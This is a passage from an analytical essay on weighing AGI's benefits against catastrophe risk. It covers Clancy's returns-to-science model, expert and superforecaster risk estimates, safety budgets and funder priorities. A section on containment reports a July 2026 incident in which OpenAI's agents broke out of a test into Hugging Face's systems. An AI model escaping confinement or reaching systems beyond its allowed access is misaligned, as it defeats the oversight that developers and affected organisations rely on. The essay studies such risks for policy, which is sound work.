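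That would be an excellent trade, but the 75% and the productivity figure are both the same group's judgements, and the 75% is far higher than the median answers in surveys of researchers. The example is more useful for showing what someone would have to measure before promising that a year's delay is enough.

Rivals are another problem for Amodei's proposal. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country halted, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. A second year of delay would therefore need the rival's cooperation, and Amodei calls for coordination within the industry and between countries.

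The pauses of 2026 were much smaller. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. On Gan's figures, devoting all of a company's computing power to safety research for two weeks would make later models only about 10% less dangerous. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models in September and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. A condition is better than a fixed date when nobody knows how quickly safety research will succeed, but OpenAI decides for itself when it has met this one.

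## How well the benefits and the risks can be estimated

Most calculations so far use a probability of catastrophe that somebody judged rather than measured. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) is the clearest test of how much that probability matters and what happens when a scorer leaves it out. Clancy calculates the social return to research with and without the chance that it helps terrorists engineer viruses. He ran an Open Philanthropy programme that funded ways to make science more productive, so he was also checking whether his own grants did harm. He left out the dangers of AI because, as he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, academic science isn't the main driver of AI progress.

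### A year without science

Like Jones and Summers, Clancy imagines that the world stops doing science for a year. Incomes end up 0.25% lower than they would have been, and progress in health falls about seven months behind. But these losses take 74 years to arrive, because he assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and that the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person.

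Clancy supposes that in about 15 years small groups will be able to engineer much deadlier viruses than nature has produced, and that a year without science would delay this by a year. He also discounts everything by 2% a year to account for the chance that the world will change so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer apply.

He gives a simplified version in which a parent cares about one child and one grandchild. The extra year of danger might kill the child, and then the grandchild would never exist either, so it puts two lives at stake. Only the grandchild gets the benefits, which are 0.125% more lifetime welfare from higher income and 0.261% more from longer life. If d is the extra chance of dying in a year of danger, science is worthwhile when:

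> 2 × d < 0.125% + 0.261%

That holds when d is below about 0.2%. Clancy's preferred model, which follows the whole population, lowers the limit to 0.13%.

Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute asked how likely it was that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 4% among superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records, and 10.25% among 14 biosecurity experts. From these and related answers, Clancy derives the extra risk in each year of danger. That risk is equivalent to one more year like 2021, the worst of Covid-19, every 48 years based on the superforecasters' answers, or every two and a half years based on the experts' answers.

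| | No new danger | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per year | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring the end of civilisation | 69x | 68x | 48x |
| Extra chance of extinction per year | 0 | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which faster science does harm | None | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The returns are multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, the scale that Davidson uses. As long as civilisation survives, leaving out the pandemics makes little difference. Even on the experts' forecasts, counting them cuts the estimated value of science by less than a third.

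The last row adds the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation. It measures the future in years of the world's present welfare. On Clancy's figures, a year of science does about as much good as the whole world now enjoys in eleven days. A 1 in 625,000 chance of losing everything that comes later cancels this if the future is worth 19,000 years like the present one. The experts' risk is about 140 times as high, so 95 years are enough. (An alternative version of the model, with larger health gains, raises the two figures to 91,000 and 472.)

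Clancy translates these thresholds into discount rates for a world with a stable population and 1% income growth. Funders who trust the biosecurity experts should oppose faster science if they discount the future at less than about 1.4% a year. For those who trust the superforecasters, the cutoff is 0.05%. Davidson's rate of 0.2% lies between the two, so his answer would depend on which group he trusts.

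Clancy considers the possibility that the biology needed to cause pandemics is already in print and that only AI is needed to make it usable. Pausing science would then not prevent them, so the return to science would be positive at any level of risk. Anyone scoring AI capability work would have to count those pandemics instead.

Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right, and only about a 6% chance that extinction risk makes faster science a mistake. He recommends pursuing progress and safety as separate goals. Berger and Oehlsen, writing later for the same funder, disagree in part. They see no principled reason to set aside extreme risks because they are hard to forecast. They say the organisation's biosecurity team thinks the tournament's forecasts "badly underestimate the risks in coming decades", and they find this view unusually plausible given the team's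 expertise and newer evidence. They don't offer a replacement figure. For a funder who values the future at 1,000 years like the present, the true extinction risk would have to be about 19 times the superforecasters' estimate before faster science did harm.

### Benefits measured and benefits forecast

Clancy could estimate the benefits of science from a long record. World life expectancy rose by about four months a year for several decades before 2019, and he had to decide how much of this to credit to science. AGI has no such record, and today's AI has only a short one.

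Researchers can measure how many test problems a model solves, and companies can time their staff with and without it. Neither result is the benefit that goes into the net-value formula. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may not finish twice as many products, and customers may not want the extra ones.

Scientific results raise the same problem. Berger and Oehlsen describe a grant to the Nobel laureate David Baker, whose laboratory uses AI to design proteins that bind to and neutralise snake venom. Designing such a protein is an achievement, but how many lives it saves depends on trials, factories and rural clinics. If medicines that AI helps to discover spread as slowly as Clancy assumes, their effect won't show in world death rates for decades. AI might shorten those delays, but we would have to forecast that too.

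Forecasts of economic output are modest. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. With the population growing by 0.5%, that is about 2% per person, close to the average since the 1950s.

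Jones assumes 10% growth in his first model, and Growiec and Prettner assume 30% in their main case. This difference affects the score as much as a large disagreement about risk would. By Jones's rule, 10% growth justifies an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7%, but if AI added only one percentage point of growth, the limit would be 0.17%.

Medical forecasts are more dramatic. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and compared its forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that are currently impossible to eradicate. These forecasts apply only to the rapid-progress scenario, so a scorer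 who uses them must also use the risk in that scenario.

Experts disagree about scientific benefits too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Estimates of catastrophe vary even more, and can differ by a factor of more than 100.

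### The latest estimates of catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

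| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people would cause at least 820 million deaths, which is far short of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. At the same ratio, the panel's 2% and 10% would correspond to extinction risks of 0.5% and 2.5%.

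The two LEAP surveys allow a rough comparison of harms with benefits. In their forecasts, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone at once, rapid progress would lengthen the lives of people now alive on average, provided that success gave each of them more than about three and a half extra years. The forecast gain in life expectancy is ten years, although older people would gain less than newborns. Someone who expects a trillion future lives would reach the opposite conclusion, because two percentage points of added extinction risk would mean 20 billion fewer of those lives in expectation.

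Other estimates are harder to use. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes one result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions.

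This is hard to reconcile with LEAP, whose experts and superforecasters gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would kill even 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. Both sets of answers could be right only if nearly every such event were enormous, or if much of the one-in-five figure covers AI gaining a dangerous capability that nobody then uses. The Delphi experts also put false information and concentrated power among the five most severe risks. Those harms may be grave, but they might not involve any deaths, so the probability of a "catastrophic" outcome can't be multiplied by a number of deaths.

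The survey that Jones cites is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question included disempowerment, someone who expected people to survive under AI rule could give a high figure without predicting any deaths.

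The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When the same researchers were asked when very capable AI would arrive, their median answers differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about AI able to do most human professions or about the automation of labour. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also found that the institute had misreported answers to a question that asked people to predict the panel's future judgement rather than the outcome itself. The institute corrected its report.

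Estimates from famous individuals are even less comparable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of human control.

### Why superforecasters and experts differ

People in the 2022 tournament also had to predict each other's answers, and those who did this best tended to give lower risks. This is one of Clancy's three reasons for trusting superforecasters more than experts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who best predicted others' answers put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But a group can share a mistake, so its members could predict each other's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the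 risk.

His second reason is that people who are pessimistic about one subject seem to be pessimistic about others. The one-third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has almost nothing to do with asteroids, so temperament probably explains part of the gap. Clancy thinks unusually pessimistic people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters learn from events that prove them wrong.

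Clancy also cites a set of forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of the experts' estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. This is weak evidence, as he accepts. If 2.75 had been the right expectation, chance alone would have produced one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

The experts have a better record than the superforecasters at predicting AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, a secondary account of a 2025 follow-up to the tournament, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to results that AI models later achieved on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. Four related tests can't show how well either group is calibrated, but both expected slower progress than occurred.

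The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that when experts and superforecasters disagree, experts usually expect more progress. It also warns that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Both groups have since raised their expectations. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' most common answer changed from AI as the technology of the decade to AI as the technology of the century.

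The speed of AI progress matters for risk, because LEAP's experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid. If the superforecasters in the tournament had assumed slow progress and made no other mistake, correcting for it would multiply their 0.38% extinction risk by five, to 1.9%, which is still below the AI experts' 3%. The superforecasters' record is therefore a good reason to raise their estimate, but speed alone doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the two groups. Forecasters also disagree about what people would do to prevent a catastrophe. Some LEAP participants expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

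### What a failure of containment can tell us

All these forecasts came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. That incident is strong evidence against the assumption that developers can reliably confine their agents.

The attack doesn't supply a probability of mass harm. To calculate even a rate of escape, researchers would need to know how many comparable tests had run safely and how similar they were to ordinary use. They would then need a second number:

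> Chance of catastrophe through escape = chance of a serious escape × chance that the escape leads to catastrophe

If a scorer had put the chance of a serious escape at 50%, the total could only double, even if the attack proved that such an escape was certain. If the scorer had put it at 10%, the total could rise tenfold. People who already expected containment to fail should therefore change their estimates much less than people who trusted it.

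The attack is weaker evidence about the second number, because the agents weren't trying to kill anyone. An AI system that wanted to cause mass deaths would also need a weapon or control of something people depend on, and would have to overcome any remaining defences. Skill at hacking could help with some of that, so the second number should perhaps rise too, but one incident isn't enough to estimate by how much.

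A warning can also reduce later risk. Clancy shows that American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and that Covid-19 led to more clinical trials than its death toll would have predicted. OpenAI's training pauses were a response of this kind. Governments may also respond. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

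### Which estimate belongs in the score

The table below uses the earlier example of a project that saves 1 million lives and accounts for a thousandth of the total risk from AI. Its lowest and highest risk estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group, all experts, put it at 20%. The table assumes that every such catastrophe would kill everyone, which overstates the harm if some would leave survivors.

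| Estimate of total risk | Expected deaths from the project | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 9,800 | +990,000 |
| 5% (median of the 2023 survey) | 410,000 | +590,000 |
| 10.06% (average of the sceptics and the concerned) | 825,000 | +175,000 |
| 16.2% (mean of the 2023 survey) | 1.33 million | −330,000 |
| 20% (concerned group) | 1.64 million | −640,000 |

The project scores as worth pursuing with the median risk estimate from the 2023 survey, but not with the mean. For a score based on expected harm, the mean is the better choice in principle. A one in ten chance that the true risk is 50% adds five percentage points to the expected risk, and a median can leave that out completely. But a plain mean gives careless answers as much weight as careful ones, and it depends on who chose to reply.

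A weighted average handles this better, because the scorer has to say how much to trust each group and why. If the sceptics get three-quarters of the weight, as Clancy's superforecasters do, the total risk is 5.1% and the score is about +580,000. The project remains worthwhile unless the concerned group gets more than about 61% of the weight. People can use the evidence on track records to argue about whether it should get that much.

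Someone can believe that faster science is very probably safe and still calculate that its expected harm exceeds its benefit, because an unlikely possibility can account for most of the average risk. Clancy's probabilities show this, though he declined to combine them because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. If faster science changes the extinction risk only in the cases he counts as harmful or where the superforecasters are right, combining his probabilities gives an average risk of about 1 in 65,000 from an extra year of danger. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the possibility he considers only 6% likely. At that average risk, faster science would do more harm than good if the future were worth more than about 1,900 years like the present.

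Using the worst case instead would make the score useless, because almost any capability work would fail. With Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%, the project would cause 8.2 million expected deaths. A consistent pessimist would also have to assume the worst about waiting, including tens of millions of deaths a year that AGI might have prevented. High estimates are more useful for checking a project against a fixed limit, since a limit should hold even if the optimists are wrong.

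The project's share of the total risk, one thousandth, is also an assumption. If the share were one ten-thousandth, the project would score well even on the concerned group's estimate, but if it were one hundredth, the project would fail on the survey's median. A scorer therefore needs evidence about the share as much as a better forecast of the total risk.

A range shows whether such evidence is worth having. If both ends give the same answer, the scorer can proceed without settling who is right, but here the ends give different answers. With equal weight on the sceptics and the concerned, the project scores +175,000 lives. If the funder could first learn which group was right, they would cancel the project if it was the concerned, and the expected gain would rise to 495,000 lives. Learning this would be worth up to 320,000 lives, nearly five times as many as the malaria grant should save,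 provided that fewer lives than that were lost by waiting.

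## What each way of counting implies for where money and effort go

A project's score shows whether it does more good than harm. A funder with a fixed budget also has to ask what the next dollar would add. Someone could believe that AGI will be the best thing that ever happens and still give nothing towards it, because companies will pay for it anyway.

### AGI's total value and the value of another dollar

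Berger and Oehlsen look for work that markets neglect, and see very strong commercial incentives to make AI models more capable. A donor can speed up a crowded field only a little. A gift brings AGI forward by roughly the time companies would take to spend the same sum.

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on reaching AGI. The $276 million malaria grant would cover about 2.4 hours of that spending. Even if AGI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, getting it 2.4 hours sooner would save about 17,000 lives, a quarter as many as the bed nets. If companies spent only $100 billion a year, the same grant would bring AGI about a day sooner and save about 170,000 lives. The two uses of the money would save the same number of lives if companies spent about $256 billion a year.

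This assumes that a donor's dollar achieves as much as a company's, and that companies don't cut their own spending in response. A donor might do better by backing a promising idea that companies have overlooked.

Crowding reduces a project's harm as well as its benefit. A gift that brings AGI forward by 2.4 hours also takes away only 2.4 hours of safety work. So crowding can make a good project unimportant, but it can't make a harmful project good.

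### What each position would fund first

The table applies each of the five positions to an extra donation.

| What the funder counts | First choice | Capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefits alone | Global health | Welcome, but companies already pay for it |
| Extinction risk against growth | Safety work | Worthwhile while the growth justifies the risk |
| Lives risked against lives saved | Safety work or global health, depending on the risk | Worth speeding up if the risk is low or waiting doesn't reduce it |
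| Future generations as well | Safety work | Worth delaying if that makes survival more likely |
| A fixed limit on risk | Independent testing and enforceable rules | Stopped above the limit |

A funder who counts only direct benefits would put global health first and delaying AGI last. Average research scored 45x in Davidson's estimate, far below the 1,000x that his employer required. Beneficial applications, such as AI tools for diseases of the poor, could reach 1,000x because the patients have too little money to attract companies. This funder also has a reason to pay for some safety work. Berger and Oehlsen point out that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set off a public backlash that held back American nuclear power for decades. An AI disaster could deprive the public of decades of benefits in the same way.

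Someone who weighs growth against extinction would rank medical applications above those that only raise incomes, because in Jones's model longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes do. Medical research also matters to someone who compares lives risked with lives saved, because treatments that slow ageing without AGI would let people wait longer for a safer launch.

Counting future generations makes health programmes and beneficial applications rank much lower. Delaying AGI ranks close to safety work if it gives researchers time they can use, and capability work could rank first if someone showed that it makes extinction less likely.

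A limit on risk requires testers and inspectors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, describes the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the funds it covers. His priorities include certificates for data centres, speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants to support AI healthcare, so his list doesn't fit any single row of the table.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

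Berger and Oehlsen give three reasons for spending most of their AI money on preventing the worst cases: those cases are extremely bad, the market badly neglects opportunities to prevent them, and Coefficient Giving is very small compared with all AI funding, research and policy. Because it is so small, its grants don't have to reflect the ideal mix of capability and safety work for the world. It can fund the largest gap and leave the rest to companies.

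The market leaves this gap because a company that reduces the risk of catastrophe can't charge everyone it protects. Competition widens the gap, because precautions such as protecting models from theft take up researchers' time that could go into making the models more capable. Many current and former employees of leading AI companies describe "regretful racing", in which they would rather be more careful but feel that rivals are rushing ahead.

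Since that essay, the organisation has greatly increased its giving. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In July it also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase that *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls a one-off surge.

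At $4,100 per death averted, $1 billion for bed nets would save about 244,000 lives. If only people alive today count, $1 billion for AI safety would do as much good by cutting the risk of extinction by one in 34,000, or about 0.003 percentage points. That is 0.06% of the total risk if the total is 5%. If the total is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the last section thought, the same cut is 2.5% of it, which is much harder to achieve.

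Nobody has measured how much risk safety grants remove, so similar budgets don't show that the two causes do similar amounts of good. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the organisation's traditional aim as moving money between areas until another dollar does about as much good in each. With larger budgets, it now wants to focus less on such trade-offs and more on creating organisations that can use large sums. Some of its best grants went to groups that existed only because its staff had recruited a founder.

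This makes people scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that a new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage. But if it is right, a person who can start or find good safety projects may achieve more than another donor.

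Coefficient Giving also funds research that might add to the danger. Its metascience programme tries to improve how people fund and conduct science, and faster progress in biology could help someone engineer a pandemic. It therefore directs about 20% of that portfolio to work that also helps biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough for the portfolio as a whole to reduce biological risk.

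For that to be true, each dollar in the protective fifth has to remove at least four times as much danger as the average dollar in the rest adds. They publish no estimate of either amount. The method is also flawed because, if the protective grants are worth funding on their own, the organisation should make them anyway, and they don't justify the other grants. Each of those still needs benefits larger than its own expected harm.

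### How much a government might spend on AI safety

Jones wrote his 2025 paper for governments rather than donors, and he assumes that someone will build advanced AI. He asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response, mostly by limiting their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

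Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 that an average American would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death is more than 5% of output per head each year. But it would be a sensible price only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones adds a term for effectiveness:

> Share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, at $56,000 a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying them by the 180 years gives optimal safety spending of 1.8% of annual consumption.

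In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, of which money can remove at most half. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%. On these assumptions, Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If money could remove at most a fifth of the risk, they should spend 5.9% of GDP a year.

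Jones then runs the model 10 million times, varying the risk from zero to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the effectiveness of a year's GDP from zero to 99%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. These results count only people alive today. Also counting one future generation of the same size raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

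These figures look too high under Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 for ten years would cost each person about $88,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years' costs included, the best amount to spend in his main case is zero, because even the first dollar of safety spending buys only about 42 cents of benefit.

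With the correction, each of Jones's ten-year spending figures applies to a risk ten times as large. His 15.8% is right for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% he calculates for a 0.5% risk is right for a 5% one. Risks of 10% and 5% are also the two median answers in the survey he cites, although the survey's questions also covered permanent disempowerment and weren't limited to the next decade. Under his main assumptions about effectiveness, some spending is worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. By a rough recalculation, any spending is worthwhile in only about 15% of his runs, instead of 67%.

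The first few billion dollars could still be a bargain. The simpler formula gives 0.18% of GDP after the same correction, or about $54 billion a year, because it assumes that a 1% rise in spending helps as much when budgets are tiny as when they are huge. The funders in the bulletin expect to give around $1.8 billion in 2026, a total that includes some double counting and leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, about 55 times the funders' total. The case for spending that much depends on whether early safety work is unusually productive, which nobody knows.

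It would also be hard to spend $100 billion a year well when the field is already short of people to direct $2 billion. But most of the cost of Covid was lost activity rather than research. Slower AI development could count as spending in the same way, since people would give up some growth to reduce the risk. Jones raises this option in the slides, and also asks whether developers should concentrate on narrower medical AI and whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and use the revenue for safety research.

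### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a list of projects the American government could fund. Most of the money would go to biological defences, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that checks water for new pathogens. The list also includes measures against nuclear war and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

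They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and suppose that the package lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes the test even though they count only American lives. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

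Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. With a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, it would be more than 20 times the cost. The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest part of their argument. They defend the lower figure by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment clarifies what the estimate means but adds no evidence for it.

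The AI part of the package can pay for itself with a much smaller reduction in risk. On their most cautious figures, $10 billion for AI safety is worth spending if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. They cite an estimate that existential risk from AI is 10% over the next century, or about 1% per decade, so the work would have to remove roughly 1/650 of one decade's risk.

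The spending is harder to justify to a donor who counts every life equally, because bed nets save lives so cheaply. If the whole package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide at about $80,000 each, almost 20 times the cost of saving a life with nets. To match the nets, the $10 billion of AI work would have to cut the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. A project can therefore be a poor use of a donation but an excellent use of American taxes, because the government is comparing it with road safety and pollution rules, where saving a life can cost millions.

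Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to count future generations at full weight. That policy could justify paying researchers large salaries to stop developing technologies that pose even tiny risks, or cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges. They expect voters to reject it, and they argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Governments could still pay for a few refuges if citizens were willing to contribute for the sake of later generations.

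Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years is about $1 billion a year, while Jones's 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Both papers count mainly people alive today and put similar values on a life. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of particular measures, while Jones assumes that extra spending will continue to buy something useful.

### What a day's delay is worth in bed nets

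One back-of-the-envelope estimate, based on a comparison with GiveWell's charities, puts the value of postponing AGI by a day at about $0.5 billion. It assumes that the charities can save a life for $10,000, or about $0.50 per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing 10 billion people, postponing it by a day adds an expected 1 billion days of life, which are worth $0.5 billion at that rate.

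The figures used for the malaria grant give a lower price. A child saved for $4,100 might live another 60 years, which is about $0.19 per day of life. At that rate, if 8.2 billion people face a 10% risk, a day's delay is worth about $150 million.

The estimate leaves out the other 90% of cases, in which AGI works and the delay holds back its cures. About 170,000 people die each day, so a day's delay means an expected loss of 153,000 lives that AGI would have lengthened. If each person would have gained 20 years, that is 3.1 million years of life lost. Postponing the catastrophe gives people only 2.2 million years, so with these deaths included, the delay does slightly more harm than good.

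It also leaves out any safety work done during the extra day. Suppose this work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so a year's delay would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. One day's share of that cut is worth 13.5 million years of life if survivors have 60 years left on average. The table shows the running total, first for AGI that adds 20 years to people's lives and then for AGI that lets them live another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model.

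| What the estimate includes | AGI adds 20 years | People live another 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe comes a day later | +$150 million | +$150 million |
| Cures also come a day later | −$60 million | −$14.5 billion |
| A day of safety work as well | +$870 million | +$7 billion |

Whether delay is worthwhile depends mainly on whether people use the time to make AI safer. With 20 extra years of life at stake, a year's delay has to cut the 10% risk by only 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. With 1,400 years at stake, it has to cut the risk by about 0.67 points, which is close to the break-even figure from comparing lives risked with lives saved.

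A lower starting risk can also reverse the answer on whether delay helps, because safety work has less risk to remove. If that work still removes a tenth of the risk each year, delay helps when the risk is above about 2% in the first case and about 7% in the second.

The $870 million figure is the most that a donor who could otherwise fund bed nets should pay for a day's delay, and it doesn't show that anyone can buy one for that amount. At that price, the $276 million malaria grant would have to buy a delay of about eight hours. Paying one company to stop wouldn't be enough if its rivals carried on. A campaign for regulation might delay all of them, but its chance of success is hard to estimate, and it might produce rules that slow AI without making it any safer.

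### Scoring projects separately

So far, capability work has mostly meant anything that brings AGI closer. Differential development instead puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, whom Berger and Oehlsen quote, argues that maximising profit won't automatically lead in the right directions. A funder who accepts this has to score each project separately, as in the three invented examples below.

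| Project | Lives saved directly | Change in extinction risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable general model | 1 million | +1 in 4,000 | −1.05 million |
| Software that designs drugs | 200,000 | +1 in 1 million | +192,000 |
| Monitoring sewage for new viruses | None | −1 in 100,000 | +82,000 |

The three projects do more harm than good when they are scored together as "AI and biotechnology", with a total of −776,000 lives. But two of them are worth funding when each project is scored separately, so the funder can support those two without funding the general model.

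The main objection is that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. Berger and Oehlsen quote the scientist Michael Nielsen, who points out that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the benefits without learning the physics behind the weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, similarly wrote of technological power in 1955 that "its danger is intrinsic".

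Suppose the drug software works only if someone builds the general model. The two projects together score −858,000, so a government that could stop the model should still do so, even though it would lose the drugs. But if companies will build the model whatever the funder does, the software still scores +192,000. The objection therefore matters a great deal to anyone deciding about general models, but much less to a donor who wants to build something useful on top of one.

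The donor has to check that the application won't encourage companies to build the model. In this example, the software would do more harm than good if it raised the chance that they build it by more than about 18 percentage points. An application for patients who can't pay much is less likely to encourage them than one that opens a large new market. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on research and policy to help AI improve health and well-being, particularly for the world's poor.

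Safety work needs the same check. Self-driving cars became more useful as they became safer, and an AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. Some safety research could therefore bring in money for more capable models. Berger and Oehlsen welcome this overlap because it helps people benefit from AI sooner, but a funder worried about speed would have to score such research lower. The same applies to their support for high-skill immigration, which they count among their efforts to capture AI's benefits. An engineer who moves to the United States might join a safety team or help a company build its next model, so the score of an immigration grant depends on how many engineers do each.
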